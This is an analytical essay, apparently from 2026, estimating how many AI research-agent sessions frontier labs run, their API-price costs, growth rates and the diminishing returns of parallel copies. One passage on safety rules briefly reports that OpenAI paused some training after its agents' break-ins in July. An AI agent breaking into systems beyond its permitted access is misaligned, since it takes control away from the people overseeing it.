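In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) gave the first such count. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of running time by one agent) for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked. OpenAI updated the figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the October figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per human workday.

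These figures measure how long agents work, not how much research they produce. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the August figure as more than three days of research output for each day that people work, but an agent that spends eight hours on a failed attempt also adds one agent-workday.

OpenAI's definitions are loose in other ways too. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The figures cover most but not all use of coding agents, because the tools change so fast. Running time presumably includes time an agent spends waiting for a program to finish, when it needs little computing power. Some of the agents probably run on smaller models rather than OpenAI's strongest one.

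### A few thousand sessions

The August figure of 3.1 agent-workdays is 24.8 hours of running time, so the average researcher had the equivalent of about one session running around the clock on a working day. October's 5.7 agent-workdays is 45.6 hours, or 1.9 sessions. If researchers work five days a week, the averages over all seven days are 0.7 and 1.4 sessions.

The September post gives only ratios, so calculating a total requires the number of researchers. Epoch AI estimates that all the frontier labs together have about 10,000 staff, many of them not researchers, so OpenAI's research organisation probably has between 1,000 and 5,000 people. If it had 2,000, about 2,100 sessions were running in August and 3,800 in October. The range of 1,000 to 5,000 people gives 1,900 to 9,500 sessions for October.

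This is well below what OpenAI's chips could support. By the earlier calculation, which used Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, 5 per cent of the company's compute at that time could have run 55,000 to 500,000 sessions, depending on how much the agents read. The gap suggests that chips did not limit the number of research agents in October, though each session of a newer, larger model may need more compute.

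The load is uneven over the day. The Rundown AI reports that in October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had daily peaks averaging at least four agents at once. These peaks include subagents, which other agents start to handle parts of their tasks. If the peaks all came in the same afternoon hours, 2,000 researchers would need at least 5,300 agents then, and far fewer at night.

It is also uneven between people. The best data come from *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The study counted two agents as simultaneous if they worked in separate threads and overlapped for more than 30 seconds. In one week of June, 28.6 per cent of Codex users at OpenAI ran five or more agents simultaneously at some point. Only 10.7 per cent never ran more than one at a time, compared with about two-thirds of users outside the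 company.

On 11 June the median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours of agent time per day, the equivalent of three agents running around the clock. These figures cover the whole company, including lawyers and recruiters, so they aren't directly comparable to the research figures. But they suggest that the average of one or two sessions per researcher combines many people who use agents for part of the day with a few who run several at once.

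### What the agents do with the time

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the output. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

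Agents have replaced some of the help that colleagues used to give. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one stopped holding them. Researchers who run experiments also ran more of them per person in August than at any time since OpenAI began tracking this in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its compute grew significantly over the same period, so agents don't account for all of the increase.

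To measure success, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them and estimate how long each would have taken a person. The Rundown AI gives the share that agents completed without help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 per cent | 35 per cent |

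Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated during those months, so part of the improvement may come from choosing tasks better. The success rates in the September post exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. If those tasks failed more often than the rest, the true rates were lower.

Agents succeed more often when a person steps in. In the six months before the September post, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim fits the table only because the intern works under human direction.

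An agent-workday is therefore probably worth much less than a person's workday, and a survey in the November post allows a rough estimate. The median of 101 respondents would hypothetically have given up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If this means that six people with agents do as much as ten without, the agents replace four people. At October's rate the six would use about 34 agent-workdays a day, so it would take about eight and a half agent-workdays to match one human workday.

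Li and Bye compared agents and people by hours alone, which in effect sets that number at one. The survey is a weak basis for a conversion, because it records opinions about a hypothetical trade and because the conversion assumes that a team's output is proportional to its size. Still, it provides the only published figure that compares the value of agents with that of the researchers who use them. For a staff of 2,000, that figure implies that the agents' contribution in October was equal to that of about 1,300 additional researchers.

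### Spending at API prices

OpenAI also reports what its researchers' use of agents would cost at API prices, the rates it charges outside customers. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. By October, the median had reached $2,400 a day.

The two August figures set a minimum for the average. Suppose that the lower half of researchers spent nothing, the next 40 per cent exactly $600 each and the top 10 per cent exactly $7,000 each:

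*0.4 × $600 + 0.1 × $7,000 = $940*

The true average must be higher, because each group spent more than this. A lognormal distribution through both points, a standard choice for quantities with a few very large values, has an average of about $3,800. We can't tell how closely real spending follows that curve at the top, where most of the money is.

Dividing by 24.8 hours of running time gives at least $38 per agent-hour, or about $150 using the lognormal average. The $38 minimum is close to the $50 implied by Li and Bye's revenue figures for Claude Fable 5.

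OpenAI probably pays much less than API prices to run these agents, since API prices include profit and the cost of training the model. Those prices also depend on how fast the customer wants the tokens. Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer, gave an example with OpenClaw, an agent program he created before joining the company. According to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*, he ran 100 Codex agents simultaneously for 30 days, and OpenAI covered the bill. The same work would have cost about $300,000 without "fast mode".

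The 100 agents ran for 72,000 hours in total, so the price was about $18 per agent-hour in fast mode and $4 without it. Faster service costs more to provide, but a researcher can raise spending more than fourfold by switching on fast mode, without starting any new sessions.

Steinberger's agents used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests, or about 79,000 tokens per request. That is close to the median in Quilici and colleagues' recordings, so here too most of the tokens were probably history that the agents reread. (Altman's figure of 100 billion tokens a month for OpenAI's heaviest internal user presumably leaves this project out.)

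Prices can also be lower than cost. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that OpenAI let OpenClaw's users run agents through Codex on a $23-a-month subscription. Anthropic blocked subscribers to two of its plans from using programs like OpenClaw because it concluded that a flat fee could not cover the cost of the compute.

Johnston and colleagues note that OpenAI's own staff have free and unlimited use of its agents. A researcher may therefore give an agent a task that is worth far less than its API price, so the API price of the tokens used doesn't show how much the work is worth to OpenAI. The API price is most informative when chips are scarce, because if customers would have bought the same tokens, it is roughly the revenue that OpenAI gives up by letting its researchers use them.

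### How fast use is growing

At OpenAI, the use of agents grew fastest in the research department. Johnston and colleagues found that the median researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The companion post, OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), gives the increase as 56-fold, compared with 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal. The measure counts only output tokens, so rereading input does not inflate it.

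Growth of 56-fold in seven months is a doubling about every five weeks. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found a similar rate in spending at API prices. The analysis uses breakpoint fits, which estimate separate growth rates before and after some date, so the monthly doubling describes only the recent data. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* dates the finding to 5 October, before OpenAI published its October figures. Those figures match the finding well, since median spending rose fourfold in about two months after mid-August.

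Running time has grown more slowly:

| Measure | Period in 2025 and 2026 | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens, median researcher | November to June | 56-fold | 1.2 months |
| Spending at API prices, median researcher | mid-August to October | 4-fold | 1 month |
| Running time, 99th-percentile employee | April to June | 1.9-fold | 2.3 months |
| Running time, whole research organisation | mid-August to October | 1.8-fold | 2.3 months |

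The top two rows describe the median researcher, who used agents only modestly at the start of 2026 and was far behind the heavy users. Heavy users account for much of the total, but their agents' running time grew by a smaller percentage than other people's, at least in the spring.

Spending can also rise because each hour of agent time becomes more expensive. Willison (2026) estimates from OpenAI's chart that median spending rose from about $150 a day in June and July to about $600 in late August, and guesses that researchers had gained access to a new model. Averaged over the summer, that jump is consistent with spending doubling every month, but it needn't repeat every month.

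The last row is the best guide for counting copies because it covers the whole research organisation and measures sessions directly. The Rundown AI also reports an elevenfold increase in running time up to October. If that increase began in March, like the success rates, running time doubled every two months, close to the rate in the table.

### From thousands of sessions to 300,000

Dean forecasts that the leading company will run 300,000 copies in the first quarter of 2027. The table shows how far OpenAI was from that number in October 2026, and when it would reach it if the number of sessions kept doubling at either rate.

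| Research staff | Sessions in October 2026 | Doublings needed | Date if doubling monthly | Date if doubling every 2.3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,900 | 7.3 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| 2,000 | 3,800 | 6.3 | April 2027 | December 2027 |
| 5,000 | 9,500 | 5.0 | March 2027 | September 2027 |

The unknown headcount affects the answer less than the growth rate does, since a fivefold range in staff changes the answer by little more than two doublings. On the running-time trend, OpenAI would reach 300,000 sessions six months to a year later than in Dean's forecast, around March 2028, when it hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

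Matching the output of Dean's copies would take longer, because each of them writes 230 tokens a second. Steinberger's 100 agents each processed about 2,300 tokens a second, nearly all of them input. If they read 25 tokens for each one they wrote, as Epoch AI assumes for coding, each agent wrote about 90 a second. If their ratio of input to output was instead that of the median request in Quilici and colleagues' recordings, each wrote about 11. OpenAI would need between one and four more doublings to make up the difference, unless its agents became faster.

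The trend will probably slow before then. OpenAI's spending on compute is growing about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI. Running time that doubles every 2.3 months grows 39-fold a year, and running time that doubles monthly grows about 4,000-fold. Chips also get better at running agents each year, but not by nearly enough to make up the difference. Running time can therefore keep growing at either rate only if agents take a larger share of the company's compute. If they started at 1 per cent, they would need all of it in under eight months if running time doubled monthly, or in under two years if it doubled every 2.3 months.

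Part of the past growth also came from staff adopting Codex, which can happen only once. Through August 2025, the average OpenAI worker used Codex for less than 10 per cent of their tokens. By June 2026, Codex produced 99.8 per cent of the output tokens staff generated with Codex and ChatGPT. Almost no non-users remain, so further growth has to come from more agents per person or from agents that work for longer.

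Human attention may limit how many agents each person can run. With 2,000 researchers, 300,000 sessions would be 150 each. Steinberger's team of three ran 100 agents, or about 33 each, on work such as reviewing code changes and removing duplicate reports, where mistakes are fairly easy to notice. OpenAI's researchers already complain about "AI slop" and the agents' research judgement, and if someone has to check every result, more agents mean more checking. The number of agents could still grow very large if agents start and supervise most of the others, as they already can on a small scale with subagents.

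Safety rules can also slow growth. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects progress in AI to depend increasingly on labs' confidence that they can monitor their models. OpenAI paused some training after its agents' break-ins in July. On 7 August it confined GPT-6 Astra, then its newest model, to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models of Astra's class fell by 59 per cent. Work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity.

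That episode concerned training, but a similar rule for research agents would probably have a similar effect. The company would run fewer copies of its strongest model and more of its weaker ones, and its total number of sessions might hardly change.

### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic measures automation by the share of research work that its model, Claude, leads. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the labs divide their compute.

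"Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken data pipeline, tested it, and asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Anthropic weights the tasks by the time people would spend on them, and Claude itself provides some of the ratings.

The share can't be converted into a number of sessions, because a few efficient agents or thousands of wasteful ones could account for the same 26 per cent. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates a larger speed-up. The roughly twofold figure, which METR attributes mostly to AI, is a 1.9-fold pace of improvement on clearly defined tasks, with a 95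 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

By the same law, Claude would have to do 47 per cent of the work instantly to produce that gain. Its share may have risen a great deal between August and October, but it seems more likely that Claude also speeds up work that people still lead. The survey at OpenAI suggests a similar gain, since six people doing the work of ten are each 1.67 times as productive.

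Outsiders can't check METR's judgement in detail because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and gains on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to research with vaguer goals.

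In November 2026 Amodei announced a trial in which Anthropic waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more powerful. Agents running on the previous model presumably continue that work during the wait. If a lab replaces its best model every two or three months, two weeks is about a fifth of the new model's time as the strongest available. The rule therefore has little effect on the number of research agents but a noticeable effect on how good they are.

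Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it has not yet built a system that designs and develops its own successor without people, and that such a system is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Building one would require enough compute as well as better models.

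## How many copies would be useful

A lab with enough compute for hundreds of thousands of research agents would still have to find useful work for all of them. If two researchers run the same experiment without knowing it, the second result is worth very little, and this happens more often as the number of researchers grows. Economists describe the loss with an exponent:

*research effort = N^λ*

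N is the number of researchers working at the same time, and λ (lambda) usually lies between 0, where extra researchers add nothing, and 1, where nobody duplicates anyone's work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) take this formula from a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones and apply it to AI research.

Suppose a lab replaces 1,000 researchers with 300,000 copies, each as good and as fast as one of the researchers. The table shows what the formula predicts for two values of λ.

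| | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort from 300 times as many researchers | 10 times | 54 times |
| Effort from twice as many researchers | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| Increase in number needed to double effort | 5.7-fold | 2.7-fold |

Under this formula, each additional copy always helps, but less than the one before. Once the lab has 300,000 copies, another 1,000 would add 13 per cent of what the original 1,000 people contributed if λ is 0.7, and about 1 per cent if it is 0.4. Well before it reaches 300,000 copies, the lab might do better to use the chips for experiments than for more copies.

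### Where the values of lambda come from

Both values rest on weak evidence. Greenblatt judges that doubling a lab's staff with people of equal quality is worth about as much as making the existing staff work 1.3 times as fast, which implies a λ of 0.38. The higher value, 0.7, is a convention in growth modelling and doesn't come from measurements of AI research.

Historical data can't settle the matter, because they reveal only a ratio. Jones's full model has a second exponent, β, for how quickly ideas get harder to find:

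*growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = N^λ ÷ A^β*

A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a lab needs half as much compute to train an equally good model. When growth is steady, A grows λ ÷ β times as fast as research effort, N. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. Setting λ and β both to 0.4 fits that history exactly as well as setting both to 0.7.

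In this model, with either pair of values, 300 times as many researchers would eventually make algorithms 300 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. But progress would at first be 10 times faster with one pair and 54 times faster with the other. The speed of progress in the early months of automation therefore depends on the number that we can't estimate from past growth.

A λ based on human staff might not apply to copies. Copies need no training period, and the lab can give each one the full record of earlier experiments. But copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, which would make duplication worse.

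Chan et al. (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue for large gains by considering the reverse. They expect AI progress would slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if today's researchers worked at a tenth of the speed. By the formula, the slower researchers would do a tenth of today's work, but the smaller group would still do 20 to 40 per cent of it.

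### Trammell's ceiling on parallel work

N^λ rises without limit as N grows, so the formula implies that a lab with enough copies could make any amount of progress in a day. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers using today's tools could do that in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

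His paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* sets out the full model, which adds an input called parallelization technology. This is whatever lets researchers divide work, coordinate it and recombine the results. Useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology. If a lab's methods could keep 50,000 copies productive, another 250,000 would add nothing until the methods improved.

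Trammell identifies two causes of the ceiling in AI research:

- Experiments take time. Each step of a training run needs the result of the step before, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten any one of them.
- Researchers must coordinate. They have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results and spread themselves across promising directions.

Progress after automation then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the ceiling makes no difference, and standard models such as the one Eth and Davidson built for Forethought still hold. If it rises more slowly than that supply but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, though later than those models predict. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate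 once but not indefinitely.

The argument is almost entirely theoretical. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers usually mattered more than the ceiling in the past, and says that hardly anyone has studied how high the ceiling is. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents a fixed time to work on the same task, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and recording when extra agents begin to duplicate each other's work. He also suggests examining past improvements to NanoGPT to see which ones researchers could have found at the same time and which depended on earlier ones.

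Trammell gives some reasons to doubt a low ceiling. He expects a large one-time jump in how many copies can work together, because they start with identical knowledge and can share code and records instantly. He also accepts that automation could speed up research in ways that don't depend on the number of copies, such as making each one smarter. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) goes further. It calls it a strong assumption that even millions of AI researchers would have a negligible effect, and treats the growing difficulty of research as perhaps only a minor friction. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects no speed-up, but Trammell also expects a great one, and argues that we can't predict its size from the number of copies.

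### How well agents work together now

Experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) give some idea of how hard coordination is. Agents worked together efficiently when one used another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but they did badly as long-lived equals with their own goals.

In one experiment in *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026), four agents had to make a decision together. The evidence they all shared pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few of them had the facts that pointed to the right one. Groups from most model families chose correctly in 17 to 36 per cent of runs, while a single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85 per cent of runs, and Azhar and Warren say the reasons are unknown.

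Research agents face the same problem whenever one of them learns that a popular idea doesn't work. A lab could reduce this problem by making every agent write its results to a shared log, but with hundreds of thousands of agents, no agent could read the whole log.

The number of copies that would be useful is probably rising. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Epoch AI expected labs to move from writing instructions for groups of agents to training models for group work. Better memory and richer communication between agents would also help them coordinate, but wouldn't make training runs finish sooner.

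### Naam's case against agent swarms

The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he accepts that many agents working in parallel can solve problems faster. But in the experiments he reviews, their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

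Naam compares the experimental results with the curves assumed in models of an intelligence explosion, first for 100 agents and then for a billion. At a billion agents they differ by orders of magnitude, but that estimate depends on extending the experimental curves far beyond the data. Naam acknowledges that he has less data than he would like and that the returns may change.

He also cites figures from OpenAI, where researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. These figures would imply a λ of about 0.1, far below either value in the table, if the number of experiments measured research effort, but it does so poorly. Chip supply limits how many experiments a lab can run, however many agents it has. Agents also spend tokens on fixing code, watching training runs and analysing results, and some of that work makes each experiment more informative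 without adding to the count.

The economics writer Noah Smith, who republished the essay on his blog, says in his introduction that he isn't sure how much the limits of swarms matter while the underlying models keep improving so steadily. He also mentions a possible counterexample, since many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The solution shows that a swarm can solve a very hard problem, but we can't tell what the extra agents contributed without knowing how a much smaller group would have done. Mathematics also suits swarms unusually well, because agents can check a proof without running an experiment.

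### What AI researchers expected

The only study to ask AI researchers directly about abundant labour predates these swarms. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked each to imagine that the company had 30 digital copies of every employee, each as skilled as the original and 30 times as fast, which is 900 times the labour. In this scenario, the company got free compute to run the copies, while its compute for experiments and training kept growing at the usual rate.

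Each researcher then chose a past project that had lasted at least a month and estimated how much faster it would have gone. They also estimated how long several years of normal AI progress would take in the scenario. The last column below converts those answers into speeds.

| Researcher | Past project | AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 per cent faster | 1.5 to 3 times faster |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times faster | 3.3 times faster |
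| 3 | 8 to 11 times faster, possibly far more | 20 times faster |
| 4 | 10 times faster | 2.5 to 10 times faster |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 to 10 times faster |

These are small gains from 900 times the labour. Duplicated work explains only part of the shortfall. If duplication reduces the benefit of extra copies but not of extra speed, 30 copies at 30 times the speed provide between 117 and 325 times the effort. Most of the researchers said the main obstacle was the time experiments take to run, and one said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips.

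The researchers disagreed mostly about how much better the copies could use the same chips. Estimates of the gain from avoiding bugs in experiments, where "bugs" included asking misguided questions, ranged from 5 per cent to fivefold. Estimates of the gain from allocating people and chips better ranged from 5 per cent to a hundredfold. One researcher doubted that extra labour would divide neatly, because the copies might create more work for each other, such as code review, as engineers do in large companies.

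Forethought warns that the sample is small, came through the interviewers' professional contacts, and probably represents people who expect fairly rapid progress. The scenario also changes number and speed together, so the answers can't show which mattered more. Still, the researchers mostly predicted gains of ten times or less, and their caution is informative because they were probably inclined to expect fast progress.

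### Greenblatt's case for a large speed-up

Greenblatt nonetheless expects full automation to speed up progress greatly, even if AI research doesn't become self-sustaining (meaning each improvement speeds up the next enough to overcome the growing difficulty). He points out that labs have roughly tripled their staff each year while increasing their research compute about fourfold. After allowing for weaker recruits, training time and duplicated work, he estimates that tripling staff is worth only a 1.3-fold increase in speed. On this view, recent progress came mostly from compute, and labs have never had a large increase in effective labour. Automation would provide that increase because the copies would be both numerous and fast.

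He also wrote down a formula that combines the two inputs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives it as:

*software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45*

If we measure labour by its equivalent in speed, the 300,000 copies from the start of this section would make software progress 3.5 to 9 times as fast with the same research compute. For the scenario in the interviews, the formula gives progress 14 to 24 times as fast, and only one of the five researchers expected an overall pace that high. Greenblatt chose the exponents, and they matter most for large changes like these, which are far beyond anything a lab has tried.

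Greenblatt gives the example of a run of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model in which AI research only just fails to become self-sustaining. The first year after full automation still brings slightly more than two years of progress. He suspects this is too low, because the model ignores the speed and number of AI researchers outside coding. But he also cautions that the same multiple would mean less progress by then, because earlier AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements and compute may be growing more slowly.

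Greenblatt and Naam disagree less about the value of parallel agents than their conclusions suggest. Greenblatt puts a low value on extra staff, which implies that returns diminish steeply as the number of agents grows, while Naam grants that agents can speed up research. They disagree more about whether today's kind of model can produce the ideas that research needs.

Estimates of how close research is to sustaining itself also differ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency gains to population growth, because they let the same chips run more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, raised research productivity by 15 per cent. Their rough estimate for recent models is 9 per cent, and they think it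 is rising. Naam puts the shortfall at five to ten times, which is at least three times as large as theirs.

### Fewer and faster copies

Duplicated work reduces the value of extra copies but not the value of extra speed. A researcher who works twice as fast gets twice as much done without having to coordinate with anyone new. Speed also shortens work in which each step depends on the one before. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats new insight as entirely serial, an extreme case in which more copies don't help at all. An AI that thought 100 times as fast as a person could still do a year of such work in a few days.

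A lab that accepted this would run its chips differently. The table uses the example rack from the first section. It calculates effort by multiplying each session's speed by N^λ, then scales the results so that 250 sessions give 100.

| Sessions on the rack | Tokens per second, each | Effort, λ = 0.4 | Effort, λ = 0.7 | Effort, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 36 | 70 | 106 | 160 |
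| 4,750 | 9 | 32 | 79 | 190 |

Filling the memory is best only if the sessions duplicate no work. Otherwise, effort peaks when the sessions' caches take up λ ÷ (1 − λ) times as much memory as the weights. For this rack, that means 583 sessions at 54 tokens a second if λ is 0.7, or 167 sessions at 108 tokens a second if λ is 0.4. The rack has room for 8 to 28 times as many. The same ratios apply to any number of identical racks, so estimates of how many copies would fit on a lab's chips can greatly exceed the number the lab would want.

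Dean's forecast shows the same effect. In it, the leading company could run either 1.8 million copies at 45 tokens a second each or 300,000 at 230 in the first quarter of 2027. Running more copies at the slower speed produces more tokens in total, but running fewer at the faster speed provides about 1.5 times as much research effort if λ is 0.7 and 2.5 times as much if it is 0.4.

Better models can also substitute for more copies. Cunningham and colleagues derive an exponent of 0.15 to 0.3 for the value of capability relative to the number of copies, using two older studies of how training compute trades off against inference compute. This makes one point on the capabilities index, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, worth 16 to 35 per cent more copies. The 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 would be worth 11 to 120 times as many. The two studies used different tasks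 and models, and the exponent assumes that enough weak copies can always replace a strong one, which Naam disputes.

Speed matters less when agents have to wait for experiments. If a training run takes three days, a copy that can interpret the result in one minute instead of ten saves almost no time, and a lab might prefer slower copies that each look after a different run. Speed helps most in work that needs few experiments, such as theory, writing code and planning.

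Speed may also be worth less for research that depends on learning new skills. A fast copy can use what it has in its context but otherwise has only the skills it had when training ended. If a human researcher would need a year to become good at an unfamiliar problem, a copy that does a year's thinking in four days might still lack what the person would have learned.

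## What share of a lab's compute the agents would take

A lab has to take the chips for its research agents from training the next model, testing research ideas or serving customers, so the number of agents depends as much on how the lab divides its compute as on how much it has.

### Where the compute goes now

OpenAI had about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, which worked from the electrical power that OpenAI disclosed. Starting from OpenAI's cloud bill instead gives almost the same total for 2025, 1.64 million, but a higher one for 2024, 506,000. At the end of 2025 the five largest American labs compared as follows:

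| Lab | H100e in use | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

A lab may not be able to move all of this compute to research. Anthropic's total includes the chips that cloud companies use to sell access to Claude. Epoch AI estimates that these make up roughly a tenth of the total, and Anthropic may have no control over how they are used. OpenAI's total probably leaves out the equivalent chips at Microsoft.

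OpenAI's compute spending shifted from research towards customers between 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI records that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, out of a cloud bill of $6.8 billion, so about a quarter went to serving customers. In 2025 the bill was $16.3 billion. Sacra, which researches private companies, puts inference at $8.4 billion of that, or 52 per cent, while Epoch AI has used 40 per cent in its work on OpenAI's finances. The 2025 split was therefore roughly even.

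The split between research and inference may not hold for 2026. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for the year, and Sacra puts projected inference costs at $14.1 billion. That would leave more than two-thirds for research, but the two figures come from different sources, and the projection could easily be too low given how popular agents became that year.

Anthropic's figures also show most compute spending going to research, and they are more reliable because the company has filed to sell shares. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so research got 60 per cent of the total. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.9 billion on compute. Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of that went on serving customers.

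Sacra's figures put Anthropic's bill for the third quarter at nearly $10 billion, more than for the whole first half. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that about $5 billion of this went on compute rented at short notice. A lab that wants more agents next month can therefore rent more compute instead of taking it from experiments, but Anthropic says short-term compute costs significantly more than the same chips under a contract of several years.

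Training the models that a lab releases takes a minority of its research compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models. Those runs took 9.6 per cent of the total at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic training data and unreleased models.

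These are shares of spending. The final runs' share of the arithmetic is somewhat higher, because experiments tend to waste more chip time. If OpenAI's ratio still held in 2025, final runs took about 5 per cent of all its compute and other research took about 45 per cent, or nearly 800,000 H100e. Research agents compete mainly for the chips used for that other research.

### The agents' share in 2026

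OpenAI reports its researchers' use of agents only at API prices, so an estimate of the agents' share of its compute needs several assumptions:

*share = researchers × average daily spending × (cost ÷ API price) ÷ daily compute bill*

The $50 billion for 2026 comes to $137 million a day. Average daily spending per researcher in August was at least $940, and perhaps $3,800.

The ratio of cost to price is harder to estimate. Sacra puts OpenAI's gross margin at 33 per cent, so serving costs are 67 per cent of revenue. That is probably too high for API customers, because the costs include serving the many people who use ChatGPT for free. At the low end, a chip that served one frontier agent at API prices would earn back its purchase price in about six weeks, which suggests that cost is 10 per cent of price or less.

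| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Average daily spending at API prices | $940 | $2,000 | $3,800 |
| Cost as a share of API price | 10 per cent | 33 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Agents' share of all compute | 0.07 per cent | 1 per cent | 9 per cent |

The shares in all three columns are based on the assumption that researchers spend as much per day at weekends as on weekdays. If their agents don't run at weekends, the shares fall by 29 per cent.

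By October the median researcher was spending four times as much, but total running time had grown only 1.8-fold. Average spending therefore probably rose by a factor between 1.8 and 4, which makes the middle estimate 2 to 4 per cent.

Counting chips gives a much lower share. If OpenAI had 2,000 researchers, it ran about 3,800 agent sessions in October. At one GB300 chip per session, those would have used about 9,500 H100e. If OpenAI's compute was still growing fourfold a year, it had about 5 million H100e by then, and the agents used 0.2 per cent of that.

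The two methods' estimates differ by a factor of 10 to 20. This may be because API prices are even further above cost than the middle column assumes, or because researchers run their agents in fast modes that use several chips' worth of capacity per session. A reasonable estimate from both methods is that the agents would take between 0.2 and 4 per cent of the lab's compute. AI 2027 gives 4 per cent for the same year.

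Anthropic has published nothing that would support a similar estimate. But as Rijo notes, the company warns in its filing that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. That would be hard to explain if its agents were a negligible part of its research.

### A rule for dividing the chips

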